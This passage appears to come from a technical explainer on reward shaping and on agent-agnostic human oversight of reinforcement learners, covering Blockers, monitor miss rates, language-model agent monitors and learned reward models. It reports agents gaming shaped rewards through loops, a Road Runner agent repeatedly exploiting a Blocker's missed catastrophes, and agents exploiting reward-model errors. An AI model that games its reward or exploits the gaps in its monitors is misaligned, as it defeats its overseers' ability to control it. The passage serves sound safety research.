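Now let the task have its own reward of 5 for reaching the goal, with the person's bonuses on top. Walking to the goal is worth

1 + 0.95 + 0.95² × (1 + 5) ≈ 7.4,

and moving back and forth is still worth about 10.3. The agent can do slightly better by walking to the square next to the goal and turning back there, which is worth 10.7. The goal would have to pay more than about 8.7 before the person's intended route became the best policy. More training doesn't help, since a better learner just finds the loop sooner.

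*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known case from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal and added a reward that seemed reasonable. The agent rode in a loop and collected the added reward repeatedly. Similarly, if somebody gives the cup robot a small reward each time it reaches the hall with the cup, it can go in and out of the hall all day to collect more.

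### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The person assigns every state s a number φ(s), its potential. For each move from s to s′, the program adds

F(s, s′) = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

to the task reward. The agent in effect receives the potential of a state when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves.

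In the example, let φ be minus the distance to the goal, so it is −3 at the start and 0 at the goal. The added rewards compare with the simple bonuses as follows.

| Move | Simple bonus | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| From distance 3 to 2 | 1 | 0.95 × (−2) + 3 = 1.1 |
| From distance 2 to 1 | 1 | 0.95 × (−1) + 2 = 1.05 |
| From distance 1 to the goal | 1 | 0.95 × 0 + 1 = 1 |
| From distance 2 back to 3 | 0 | 0.95 × (−3) + 2 = −0.85 |

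The walk to the goal gains 1.1 + 0.95 × 1.05 + 0.95² × 1 = 3 in added reward. One step forwards and one step back gain 1.1 − 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.2925, and repeating the pair forever gains 0.2925 / (1 − 0.95²), which is also exactly 3. The task reward therefore determines which behaviour is better. In total, walking to the goal is worth about 7.5 and moving back and forth is worth 3.

The proof works for any sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … The discounted sum of the added rewards is

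[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + …

The term γφ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term. After T steps only γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials have a finite upper and lower limit and γ is below 1, the first part shrinks towards 0 and leaves −φ(s₀). Every policy that starts in s₀ therefore gains the same amount, and their ranking doesn't change. The best achievable value of each action drops by φ(s):

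Q∗_shaped(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − φ(s).

The subtraction is the same for all actions in a state, so an agent that picks the highest-valued action still picks the same one.

Bahrpeyma warns that a loop can bring added reward, contrary to a common misreading. For example, an agent that stands still three steps from the goal gets an added reward of 0.95 × (−3) + 3 = 0.15 at every step. With discounting, these rewards add up to 0.15 / 0.05 = 3, so standing still has no advantage over any other behaviour.

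### What the proof needs

If an episode ends after T steps, the term γᵀφ(s_T) doesn't shrink to zero, so lowering every potential by the same amount can change the best policy, even though the differences between states stay the same. Suppose the person lowers every potential by 10, giving the goal a potential of −10 and the start −13. Walking to the goal then gains 0.95³ × (−10) + 13 ≈ 4.4 from shaping, while moving back and forth gains 13. With the task reward included, the totals are 8.9 and 13, so the best policy is to stay away from the goal.

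The usual remedy is to set the potential to 0 at the end of an episode, whatever the person thinks of the final state. Bahrpeyma credits Grześ (2017) with showing that a learner can otherwise end up with a different solution. The protocol program therefore has to detect when an episode ends.

The γ in F must also be the one the agent uses. Abel and colleagues define γ as part of the environment, but in practice engineers often set it as an option of the learning algorithm, so even the safest kind of shaping may require the person to know this setting. Suppose the agent discounts with 0.99 and the person computes F with 0.95. Moving back and forth then yields (1.1 − 0.99 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 13, while walking to the goal yields about 8, including the task reward.

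*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that the potential form is necessary. Without further assumptions about the environment, any other added reward can make a worse policy the best one. A person who knows the environment can sometimes safely add rewards that don't have this form. If the person in the example also subtracts 1 for each step back, moving back and forth is worth only about 0.5 and reaching the goal is worth more, although no potential produces these added rewards.

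But suppose there is a slide from the square next to the goal down to the start. Two steps forwards add 2 and the slide subtracts 1, so every lap gains 1. If the reward at the goal is 4 instead of 5, endless laps are worth 7.3 and going to the goal is worth 6.5. A potential would have deducted reward for the whole distance lost on the slide. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the 1999 result by describing all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

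### What the agent gains

The ideal potential is V∗, which in the example is 5 next to the goal, 4.75 two steps away and about 4.51 three steps away. With φ = V∗, every correct move gives a total reward of 0, and a step back from distance 2 immediately gives 0.95 × 4.51 − 4.75 ≈ −0.46. The agent can therefore learn that a move was a mistake without waiting for the reward at the goal. People who need to train an agent don't know V∗, but Ng and colleagues give ways to build potentials from distances and subgoals.

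*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that a Q-learner whose table starts at 0 and that receives the shaping reward F makes the same updates as a Q-learner without shaping whose table starts at φ(s). With a learning rate of 0.5, the first move from distance 3 to 2 raises the shaped learner's entry from 0 to 0.55. The other learner's entry rises from −3 to −3 + 0.5 × (0.95 × (−2) + 3) = −2.45. Both entries rise by 0.55, so they stay 3 apart. A person can therefore use rewards to give the agent a head start without writing to its table.

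This equivalence holds for learners that store values in a table and choose actions by comparing values within a state. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it holds for neural networks. He reports an experiment by Müller and Kudenko (2025) in which adding a constant to every potential changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning, although in the ideal theory the constant makes no difference. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy but does not guarantee that the agent will find it sooner, and Bahrpeyma also cites work from 2023 in which it substantially impaired performance.

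### Advice about actions

People often find it easier to recommend an action than to rate a situation. In 2003 Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of state and action:

F = γφ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a),

where a′ is the agent's next action. The sum telescopes as before, but now it leaves −φ(s, a), which differs from action to action. The agent has to compensate by choosing the action with the highest Q(s, a) + φ(s, a).

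An agent that doesn't compensate for the potentials can do the opposite of what the person advised. Suppose a person gives every step towards the goal a potential of 1 and every step away a potential of 0. One step from the goal, stepping onto it is worth 5, while turning back once and then walking to the goal is worth 0.95² × 5 ≈ 4.5. Subtracting the potentials leaves 4 for stepping onto the goal and about 4.5 for turning back, so an ordinary learner with these values turns back.

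This kind of advice is not agent-agnostic because the compensation happens inside the agent, where a protocol program cannot read the Q-values or change how the agent compares them.

It also has a timing problem, because the program must give the agent a reward that depends on a′ before the agent has chosen a′. If the program asked the agent for an action twice, the agent would see an extra step. The program could add the missing term one step later, adjusted for discounting, but that term would exactly cancel the φ subtracted at that step, leaving only −φ for the first action.

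Abel and colleagues state in Remark 1 that for any shaping function, "including potential-based shaping, potential-based advice, and dynamic potential-based advice", some protocol produces the same rewards. Their construction defines the shaping function F on the current state alone. The remark holds for potentials on states, because the program can remember the previous state and add the difference in potential. It fails for potentials that depend on the next action, unless the agent announces that action early. The remark also covers only rewards. Even if a program could produce the right ones, the guarantee for action advice would still depend on how the agent chooses actions.

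### Potentials that change during training

A person may revise their opinion of a state while the agent is learning. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the program keeps track of time:

F = γφ(s′, t′) − φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrives in s and s′. The agent must pay back on leaving what it received on arriving. If the person raises the potential of a state while the agent is in it, the program has to apply the new number from the next arrival onwards. What remains of the sum is the potential of the first state at the start, whatever the agent does, so the agent's usual way of choosing actions still works. The conditions about limits and the end of an episode apply here too.

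Bahrpeyma points out that a weight w used to phase out a person's help belongs on the potentials, as in γw′φ(s′) − wφ(s), where w′ is the weight on arrival in s′. Multiplying the whole of F by a falling weight breaks the cancellation.

Potentials that change over time are agent-agnostic, but they may cause problems for an off-policy learner that trains from a replay buffer, because the stored rewards may include potentials that the person has since revised. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem doesn't cover this case, and a program at the boundary can't correct rewards that the agent has already stored.

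### The search for a way to use any advice

All these methods ask the person for potentials, while most people would rather just reward what they like. In 2015 Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that converts arbitrary bonuses into potentials. It learns a second table, Φ(s, a), alongside the agent's Q-table:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + α′ [ −R_human(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

R_human is the person's bonus and α′ is the learning rate of this table. The agent receives the task reward plus γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), using the latest value of Φ in both terms. Once the table has settled, the bracket is zero on average, so the added reward equals R_human on average.

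This can change the best policy even if Φ starts at zero. The agent eventually receives the plain bonuses, which can make a loop the best policy, as they did three steps from the goal. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the best policy could not change in this case, reasoning that the agent would need to compensate only for the initial potential.

Behboudian and colleagues found the error in the derivation. The agent has to compensate for the current table Φ_t, because compensating for the initial table Φ₀ is correct only for the very first state and action. Harutyunyan co-authored the correction, so little dispute remains about the mathematics.

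They tested this on a grid of four cells with a reward of 1 at the goal and a bad adviser that gave an extra reward of 1 for moves away from it. Averaged over 50 runs, the agent that compensated with Φ_t learned the shortest route, but the agent with the 2015 method did not, even when they raised its initial share of random actions from 10% to 30% and 50%.

With a good adviser, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Positive bonuses push Φ steadily further below zero. The agent compensates with the latest value of Φ, which is lower than the values used in its earlier rewards, so the recommended actions look worse than they should. The corrected method kept the best policy unchanged, which the original did not guarantee, but it lost the faster learning that the original could get from good advice.

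### PIES

Behboudian and colleagues then stopped changing the reward. In their method, policy invariant explicit shaping or PIES, the agent learns Q from the task reward alone and Φ from the person's bonuses. It picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a),

with a minus sign because Φ accumulates the bonuses in reverse. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. After that, the agent is an ordinary learner with the original rewards.

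This guarantee is weaker than the one for potentials, which keep the same policy optimal throughout training. A learner using PIES can follow bad advice as long as ξ is above zero. It then has to recover by itself, which it can do only if it still explores enough.

In the four-cell grid, an agent using PIES found the best route with both the good and the bad adviser. Good advice sped up learning only slightly, since an unadvised agent also learns such a small task within a few episodes. Behboudian and colleagues also tried a 20-by-20 grid, where the adviser gave +1 for every move right or down, towards the goal in the opposite corner. In a third task, cart-pole, the agent had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart and earned a bonus of 0.1 for pushing the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The agent learned the larger grid and cart-pole faster with PIES than without advice or with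 the corrected 2015 method.

These results are encouraging, but they slightly overstate how well the method works. The larger tasks had only good advisers. In the four-cell grid, the best C was 5 for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one, so harmful advice ran out about ten times sooner. Someone who doesn't know in advance whether the advice is good can't choose C that way. All the advice also came from fixed formulas rather than people.

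PIES also doesn't work with every agent, which is a more important drawback here. It can accept any advice because it changes how the agent chooses actions, but to do this it needs a Q-value for every action to combine with Φ. A basic policy-gradient learner has no Q-values.

### Deciding when to stop listening

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the fixed schedule with a choice at the start of each episode. The agent follows either its own policy or one learned from the adviser's bonuses. The paper treats this choice as a two-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly between two options with unknown rewards.

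Their simplest version, Lazy PIES, picks between the adviser and the agent's own policy with equal probability until the adviser's average return falls below the agent's, then drops the adviser for good. It never drops the agent's own policy, so the agent can still find the best behaviour, although one unlucky run may lead it to drop a good adviser.

Comparing past returns can be misleading because the agent is still improving. Satsangi and Behboudian show this in a 20-by-20 grid where reaching the goal earns a reward of 100 and each step subtracts 0.1. A well-meaning but mistaken adviser leads the agent to an easier exit with a reward of 5. An agent that usually chose the option with the better past returns kept following the adviser. UCB-PIES, which forecasts how much each option will improve, found the goal almost as quickly as an agent without advice. Racing PIES, a more cautious version,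 also found the goal but took longer.

With good advice, all three versions sped up learning in the grid and in cart-pole. In Pong, the researchers ran only UCB-PIES, with a trained network as the adviser, and it needed fewer episodes than an unadvised agent.

The forecasts in UCB-PIES and Racing PIES depend on assumptions that Satsangi and Behboudian themselves call strong. Each option's expected return must never fall with practice, and following one option must not affect the other. The second assumption is odd, because the agent is supposed to learn from the episodes in which it follows the adviser.

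Satsangi and Behboudian say their method can wrap around any learning algorithm. A protocol program could alternate between HumanControl and AgentControl from one episode to the next without any information about the agent. But L learns nothing under HumanControl, so the adviser's episodes couldn't speed up its learning. The experiments with learning agents used Sarsa (a relative of Q-learning) and deep Q-networks, both of which learn action values.

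### Where the question stands in 2026

Bahrpeyma's survey lists the 2015 method as having no guarantee that still holds. It places PIES outside reward shaping, among methods that guide the agent without changing its reward. The survey counts 21 methods that revise an added reward during training. Six of them have an exact guarantee that the added reward preserves the best solution, and five of those six take their information from the agent's own estimates, such as its value function or prediction errors.

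None of the 21 methods adds live human feedback to a task reward. Those that use live feedback either replace the task reward, as TAMER does, or act on the agent's policy or its updates. This may be partly because people's feedback changes with the agent's skill, so it doesn't behave like a fixed reward. Bahrpeyma chose the methods for their theoretical interest rather than through a systematic search, so the gap may be smaller in the field as a whole.

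A person who has to stay outside the agent can probably help most by choosing which states get a higher potential and letting a program calculate the added rewards. Okudo and Yamada (2021) asked people to name states on the way to the goal and turned these into potentials. For the cup robot, somebody could name "in the hall with the cup". The robot would then receive the potential when it entered the hall with the cup and lose it when it left, so it would gain nothing by going in and out.

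Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential from the preferences of a vision-language model, an AI system that can judge images against a written goal. Human preferences could be used instead. But whenever the potential changes, Müller and Kudenko's system recomputes the rewards in the agent's store of past experience, which again requires access to the agent. Bahrpeyma reports their claim of an exact guarantee but has not verified it.

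## Can a trained model take over from the human?

The programs for blocking actions and changing rewards both require the person's input at every step, and nobody can keep that up for a whole training run. When two researchers watched an agent learn the video game Pong, they took 0.8 seconds on average to judge each step. At that pace, a run of 100 million steps would take about two and a half years of nonstop watching.

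In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues built a Blocker, the trained classifier that Abel and colleagues had suggested for large environments. Stuhlmüller and Evans worked on both this project and the original framework.

### Training a Blocker

At first a person watches a new agent play a slowed-down game. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person sends a safe action to the game instead, and the agent gets a penalty in place of the usual reward. The software records each state, each proposed action and whether the person blocked it.

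After about 4.5 hours, Saunders and colleagues paused the game and trained a neural network, the Blocker, on these records. It used the screen image and the proposed action to predict whether the person would block that action. Once it did well on examples held back from its training, the game returned to normal speed and the Blocker took over from the person for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of the agent's training.

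The network outputs a number between 0 and 1, and the program blocks any action that scores above a threshold. Because letting a catastrophe through is worse than blocking a harmless action, Saunders and colleagues started with a very low threshold, which blocks far too many actions, and raised it only until the agent could learn the game.

The program also needs a way to replace a blocked action. In Pong, it always moved the paddle up. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In Road Runner, the agent had to choose again, and the program never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so the agent always had a move left.

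### Three Atari games

Nothing in an Atari game is truly catastrophic, so Saunders and colleagues declared certain events to be catastrophes.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result under the person and then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

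Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Blocking did not visibly harm learning, and the agents in Pong and Space Invaders played well. Road Runner was a less clear success. Deaths fell by a factor of 50, but the agent still died about 100 times per million frames, when the goal was zero deaths.

In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed beside that barrier and rarely went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimate that somebody would have had to watch for 70 hours to collect enough examples under those two, so they started some episodes in the centre and on the right. This is easy in a game but may be impossible with a real robot.

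### Why the Blocker has to stay

Saunders and colleagues tested whether an agent could learn from the penalties and then act without the Blocker, which would be simpler than keeping it. A person at first blocked the comparison agent's catastrophic actions, and afterwards the agent received only the penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, which is more than is needed to make an action unattractive. In Space Invaders, the learner clipped all rewards to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not be that large. The comparison agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an agent without oversight, but it did not stop causing them in any of the games.

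There were two plausible reasons why the Pong agent still attempted catastrophes. It used A3C, a policy-gradient method that picks actions at random according to the policy's probabilities, so it might occasionally pick a bad action by chance. It might also have forgotten what it had learned. Saunders and colleagues tested this by counting how many catastrophes a Pong agent attempted per episode under a Blocker, with the randomness and the learning switched on or off.

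| | Learning on | Learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of actions | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness alone did not help, but switching off learning lowered the rate in both cases. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its network's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between 10⁻⁹ and 0.3.

Saunders and colleagues conclude that the cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned about situations that no longer appear in its data. An agent that avoids the bottom of the screen stops receiving penalties for going there. Updates from the rest of the game then gradually change the network's output for that situation too, until the agent tries the forbidden move and has to relearn how bad it is. With a Blocker in place, the agent relearns this from a penalty rather than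 from an actual catastrophe.

### Other agents under the same Blocker

A Blocker uses only the screen and the proposed action, so it can oversee agents other than the one it was trained on. Saunders and colleagues tried the Pong Blocker on A3C agents with different networks and settings, on an A3C agent previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone, and on Double DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks. The Blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

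This is good evidence that oversight can be agent-agnostic, and it lets a team try several algorithms without repeating the human labour. But the danger in Pong depends on the position of one paddle, so a new agent has little chance of reaching a dangerous situation that differs much from the training data.

In Road Runner, a single agent was enough to expose a weakness in the first Blocker. Deaths stayed very low for a long time, but after about 16 million frames the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The agent had reached situations that looked unlike the Blocker's training data, and the Blocker failed to block the fatal actions.

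In Road Runner, the agent can score more by dying, because it then repeats part of Level 1, where points are easier to get than on Level 2. The Blocker also applies the penalty, so when it misses a death, the agent gets the extra points without the penalty. An agent that finds such a gap by chance has a strong incentive to return to it.

Saunders and colleagues went through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting labeling mistakes and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. They found the problem only because they were still measuring deaths long after the handover, when the person in their procedure would already have stopped supervising.

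### How a small miss rate adds up

If a Blocker misses a fraction m of catastrophic attempts, and the misses are independent, the chance of getting through n attempts without a catastrophe is (1 − m)ⁿ. The trained Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames, which is about 1,000 attempts over 100 million frames.

| Miss rate | Expected catastrophes | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
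| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 0.05 | 95% |

A classifier that catches 99% of cases would be excellent for most purposes and is almost certain to fail here.

It is also hard to tell beforehand whether a Blocker is good enough. If it makes no mistakes on k test examples of catastrophes, one can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 3/k. The Pong Blocker learned from 120 labelled catastrophes. A perfect score on another 120 would show, at that confidence, only that its miss rate was below about 2.5%, and showing that it was below 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 examples. The Pong Blocker turned out to be reliable, but its overseers could not have known this from their data.

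Assuming that the model's misses are independent is optimistic when the agent is learning. Once the Road Runner agent found a catastrophic action that the model failed to block, it repeated that action over and over, causing a large number of catastrophes.

### What the labels cost

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the human time a Blocker needs:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time per label, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the Blocker needs. For Pong,

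C = 0.8 s × 166 × 120 = 15,936 s, or about 4.4 hours.

The middle factor was small because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes all the time. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid them, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If Saunders and colleagues had started with such an agent, they would have needed

C = 0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s, or about 110 days.

Teaching a network to locate the bottom of the screen takes 11 months of work at eight hours a day. Oversight takes longer when the agent is more careful, because the person has to wait longer for each example. Even at the favourable ratio in Pong, the 60,000 test examples would take three months of continuous watching.

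Catastrophes in remote places have the same effect. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can die by walking off ledges in many rooms, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that it might need 100 million frames to reach them all. They estimate that a person would have to oversee the agent for a year or more, and conclude that their method wouldn't scale to such games. Their suggested remedies include using an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, while the person is there to block them, and calling the person only when the agent approaches unfamiliar territory. The second remedy requires that the program deciding when to call never overlook a new danger.

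Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, tried to get more out of each label by collecting labels while a planner controlled the agent. The planner used a learned model of the environment to compare random sequences of actions. In a small grid world surrounded by water, a Blocker trained on 1,000 of the planner's steps agreed with the human labels 89% of the time, compared with 78% for one trained on an ordinary learner's steps. The improvement came from fewer false alarms. Prakash and colleagues also claim that their Blockers caught more of the dangerous actions, but the recall figures they report for four sizes of training set average 98% for the planner and 98.5% for the ordinary learner.

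The results also show that a Blocker can score well on a test set and still prevent few catastrophes during training. Both Blockers trained on 1,000 steps caught at least 96% of the dangerous actions in the test set, yet a policy-gradient agent entered the water 157 times with a Blocker, compared with 188 times without one. The test set may not have resembled what the agent met in training. The agent may also have made many more attempts, since a blocked agent stays at the water's edge and can try again at once. Combining the planner with a Blocker reduced catastrophes to 22, although the planner alone had already reduced them to 100.

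### Catastrophes that give no late warning

All three Atari catastrophes were "locally avoidable", meaning that a different action just before the event prevents it. For example, the paddle can move up before it enters the forbidden zone. Saunders and colleagues chose such catastrophes so that the overseer only had to recognise when one was imminent and needed no skill at the game.

Losing a point in Pong is different because when the ball is about to pass the paddle, it is often too late to reach it. The decisive mistake may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. As with the fast car that can no longer brake, the person would have to step in much sooner, and the Blocker would have to learn from the labels when to do so. The Atari results don't cover such cases.

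*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts this timing into the labels used to train a monitor for language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, moving data and sending messages. Before each action, the monitor tells the agent to continue, asks for clarification or stops the task. For every unsafe run in the training data, the labels mark the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks a rule and the last step at which stopping still prevents the harm. For example, the monitor should let an agent open personal records for an authorised report but act before the agent sends them to an outsider. A language model produced the labels, so no person had to watch the runs step by step.

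Gu and colleagues compared monitors on five collections of recorded runs. Two of the monitors in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, are general-purpose language models instructed to monitor the runs.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 65.3% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| StepSafe (8 billion parameters) | 21.7% | 25.2% |
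| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |

The trade-off is the same as with the Blocker's threshold. ShieldAgent and AgentDoG miss few unsafe runs because they interrupt most runs, safe or unsafe. The more selective monitors miss about one unsafe run in five, which is far too unreliable for preventing catastrophic actions. The runs were also recordings, so no agent could learn to get past a monitor, as the Road Runner agent did.

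### Unfamiliar situations

Some robots use a learned safety filter that predicts the consequences of an action with a world model, a neural network trained to simulate the environment. Such a filter can guard any task policy, much like the Pong Blocker. But *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that world models can fail in situations unlike their training data. In one example, the simulated robot enters a region where it should fail, then reappears in a safe place. The filter therefore rates a dangerous action as safe, the same kind of error as in Road Runner.

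One remedy is to count unfamiliar situations as dangerous. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes an earlier filter, UNISafe, that does this when several predictors disagree. The paper's own filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. It uses recent errors to work out a range of situations the robot might be in, and assesses safety using the worst one. The filter becomes more cautious as the errors grow. This should help when small errors come before a serious one, but the filter can't adjust to the first large error until it has happened.

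### Learning when to give control back

In the Atari experiments, the person handed over to the Blocker once, and it stayed in place permanently. Robot researchers also want assistance that ends when the robot no longer needs it. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) lets the agent learn when to ask for help. After 5,000 steps, its actions matched the expert's about as well as those of an agent under constant supervision, though the expert was a trained program rather than a person. *AutoIntervene* (2026) automatically passes control of a robot to a human operator and takes it back once the robot's proposed actions pass a check.

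A person still makes the corrections in *AutoIntervene*, but Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) automate most of them in *UniIntervene*. They argue that people training robots mainly spend their effort on attempts that are safe but get nowhere. Their model estimates how promising the robot's situation is and adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of the expected rate. A single drop doesn't trigger an intervention, because a robot that is lining up a part often seems to lose ground for a moment. If the shortfall persists, a second policy steers the robot towards a promising state from an earlier recovery. Over five tasks, human intervention fell from 34.3% of steps under HIL-SERL, the method with live human takeovers, to 14.6%, while the success rate rose from 81% to 88%.

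This model learns from recorded data and then stays fixed, so it can't take account of the robot's improvement. *UniIntervene++* keeps learning alongside the robot. At each decision point, a scheduler chooses who controls the robot for the next stretch:

- the policy that the robot is learning
- a controller that guides the arm back to a successful demonstration
- a program that builds the task from basic movements and the estimated positions of objects.

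The scheduler is itself a Q-learner. Its reward is the task reward minus penalties for using either form of help and for taking a long time. The penalties favor returning control to the robot, but a scheduler that always picked the reliable helpers would never collect evidence that the robot had improved. The actual scheduler therefore regularly makes the robot work unassisted for a while. These tests become longer after the robot makes enough progress in several in a row, and shorter if it strays too far from the demonstrated path.

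Across five tasks, robots trained this way succeeded 89.67% of the time, and a person controlled only 0.77% of the training steps. With HIL-SERL, the success rate was 83.67%, and a person controlled 54.03% of the steps. In a ring-moving task, the robot's own policy controlled the robot 36% of the time at first and 91% by the end, as its success rate rose from zero to 88%.

The 0.77% figure understates how much the person was needed. Automatic or human help was still active in 56% of steps, and the robot never succeeded in the two tasks where the researchers removed the movement program. Much of the saving therefore depends on already having a program that can do a good part of the job. The figure also counts only the steps a person controlled, not the time spent watching. Human takeover remained as a safety override, mostly for early training, so somebody had to be ready to use it. *UniIntervene++*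 has automated routine help much more thoroughly than protection against catastrophes. Like HIL-SERL, it isn't agent-agnostic, and it also uses part of the policy's network to read the camera images.

### A model that supplies the rewards

A trained model can also take the person's place in the reward channel. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on comparisons. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, or that they are equally good. The reward model r̂ assigns a number to each step, and these numbers should add up to more for the better clip. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

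P(1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂₁) / (exp(Σr̂₁) + exp(Σr̂₂)),

where Σr̂₁ and Σr̂₂ are the sums over the two clips.

Suppose the cup robot carries the cup towards the kitchen in clip 1 and turns in circles in clip 2, and the model's sums are 2 and 1. The model then predicts that the person will pick clip 1 with probability e²/(e² + e) ≈ 0.73. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability given to the person's answer, which is 0.31 if they pick clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2. Training therefore widens the gap between the sums a little if they pick clip 1, and narrows it by more if they pick clip 2.

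People sometimes press the wrong button, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10% of answers are random, which changes the predicted probability of an answer from P to 0.9P + 0.05. This keeps every predicted probability at or above 5%, which limits how much a single mistake can distort the model.

In the terms of Abel and colleagues, the result is a short protocol program:

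```
LearnedReward(s, r):
    r = r̂(previous state, previous action)
    a = L(s, r)
    remember s and a
    return a
```

L still receives a state and a numerical reward, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on the model's output. However, Christiano and colleagues preferred policy-gradient methods because they expected these to work better with a reward model that keeps changing during training.

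The agent also keeps learning from the current reward model while people compare clips of its recent behaviour, and their answers update the model in the background. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results in seven Atari games were more mixed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in less than an hour.

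Comparing clips takes much less of a person's time than watching every step, but the clips show events that have already happened, so the person can't prevent an accident such as the robot falling down the stairs.

### Exploiting the reward model's errors

Every reward model makes some errors. A learning agent looks for behaviour with a high predicted reward, so it is more likely than chance to find behaviour that the model overrates. The Road Runner agent benefited from the Blocker's misses in a similar way.

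Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when people give all their feedback at the start of training. The reward model then learns only from the agent's early behaviour, and the agent later reaches situations that no one has judged. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't score, so the same rally went on endlessly. They conclude that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

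Continued feedback works especially well against behaviour the model overrates, because the agent repeats it in new clips, where a person can mark it down. Underrated behaviour is harder to correct, because the agent avoids it and produces few clips of it. More comparisons also don't correct errors made by the people comparing the clips.

Robot researchers in 2026 routinely use learned rewards. *PAKT* (2026) trains a classifier to recognise a completed task and gives the robot a reward of 1 when the classifier's score is above 0.85, and 0 otherwise. Like the Blocker's low threshold, this high one guards against the more harmful error, which here is rewarding a failure, since the robot would learn to repeat it.

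Other methods don't use a separate reward model. *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains the policy directly on comparisons, making the actions in the preferred behaviour more probable than those in the rejected one. This removes one model that an agent could exploit, but it requires access to the policy's action probabilities, which a protocol program doesn't have.

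A reward model still needs examples of dangerous states to learn from. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026), people produce these examples in a simulator learned from recordings of the real environment. In the car-racing task, a person drives for a few minutes and can leave the track without damaging anything. The person then compares pairs of clips and gives a reason for each choice. The preferred clip might get a label of 0.75 if the reason is ordinary, or 1 if the other clip is unsafe. Under the formula for comparisons, a label of 0.75 is matched when the clips' summed predicted rewards differ by ln 3 ≈ 1.1, while training on a label of 1 keeps widening the gap. The reward model learns to give leaving the track a much lower reward than driving slowly.

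In tests with real users, the reasons could make the car noticeably safer in the actual game, though its performance or other aspects of its safety sometimes got worse. The car plans its route with the learned simulator and the reward model, and no Blocker checks its actions, so it can still drive into a danger that the reward model doesn't capture.

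## Does it matter which learning algorithm is inside?

The Pong Blocker protected every agent that Saunders and colleagues tried it on, and they describe their scheme as agnostic about the inner workings of the learning algorithm. Engineers can attach the same protocol program to any agent, but agents don't all learn the same thing from it. Much of the difference depends on whether, after an override, the agent records the action it proposed or the action the environment executed.

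### One override, two possible records

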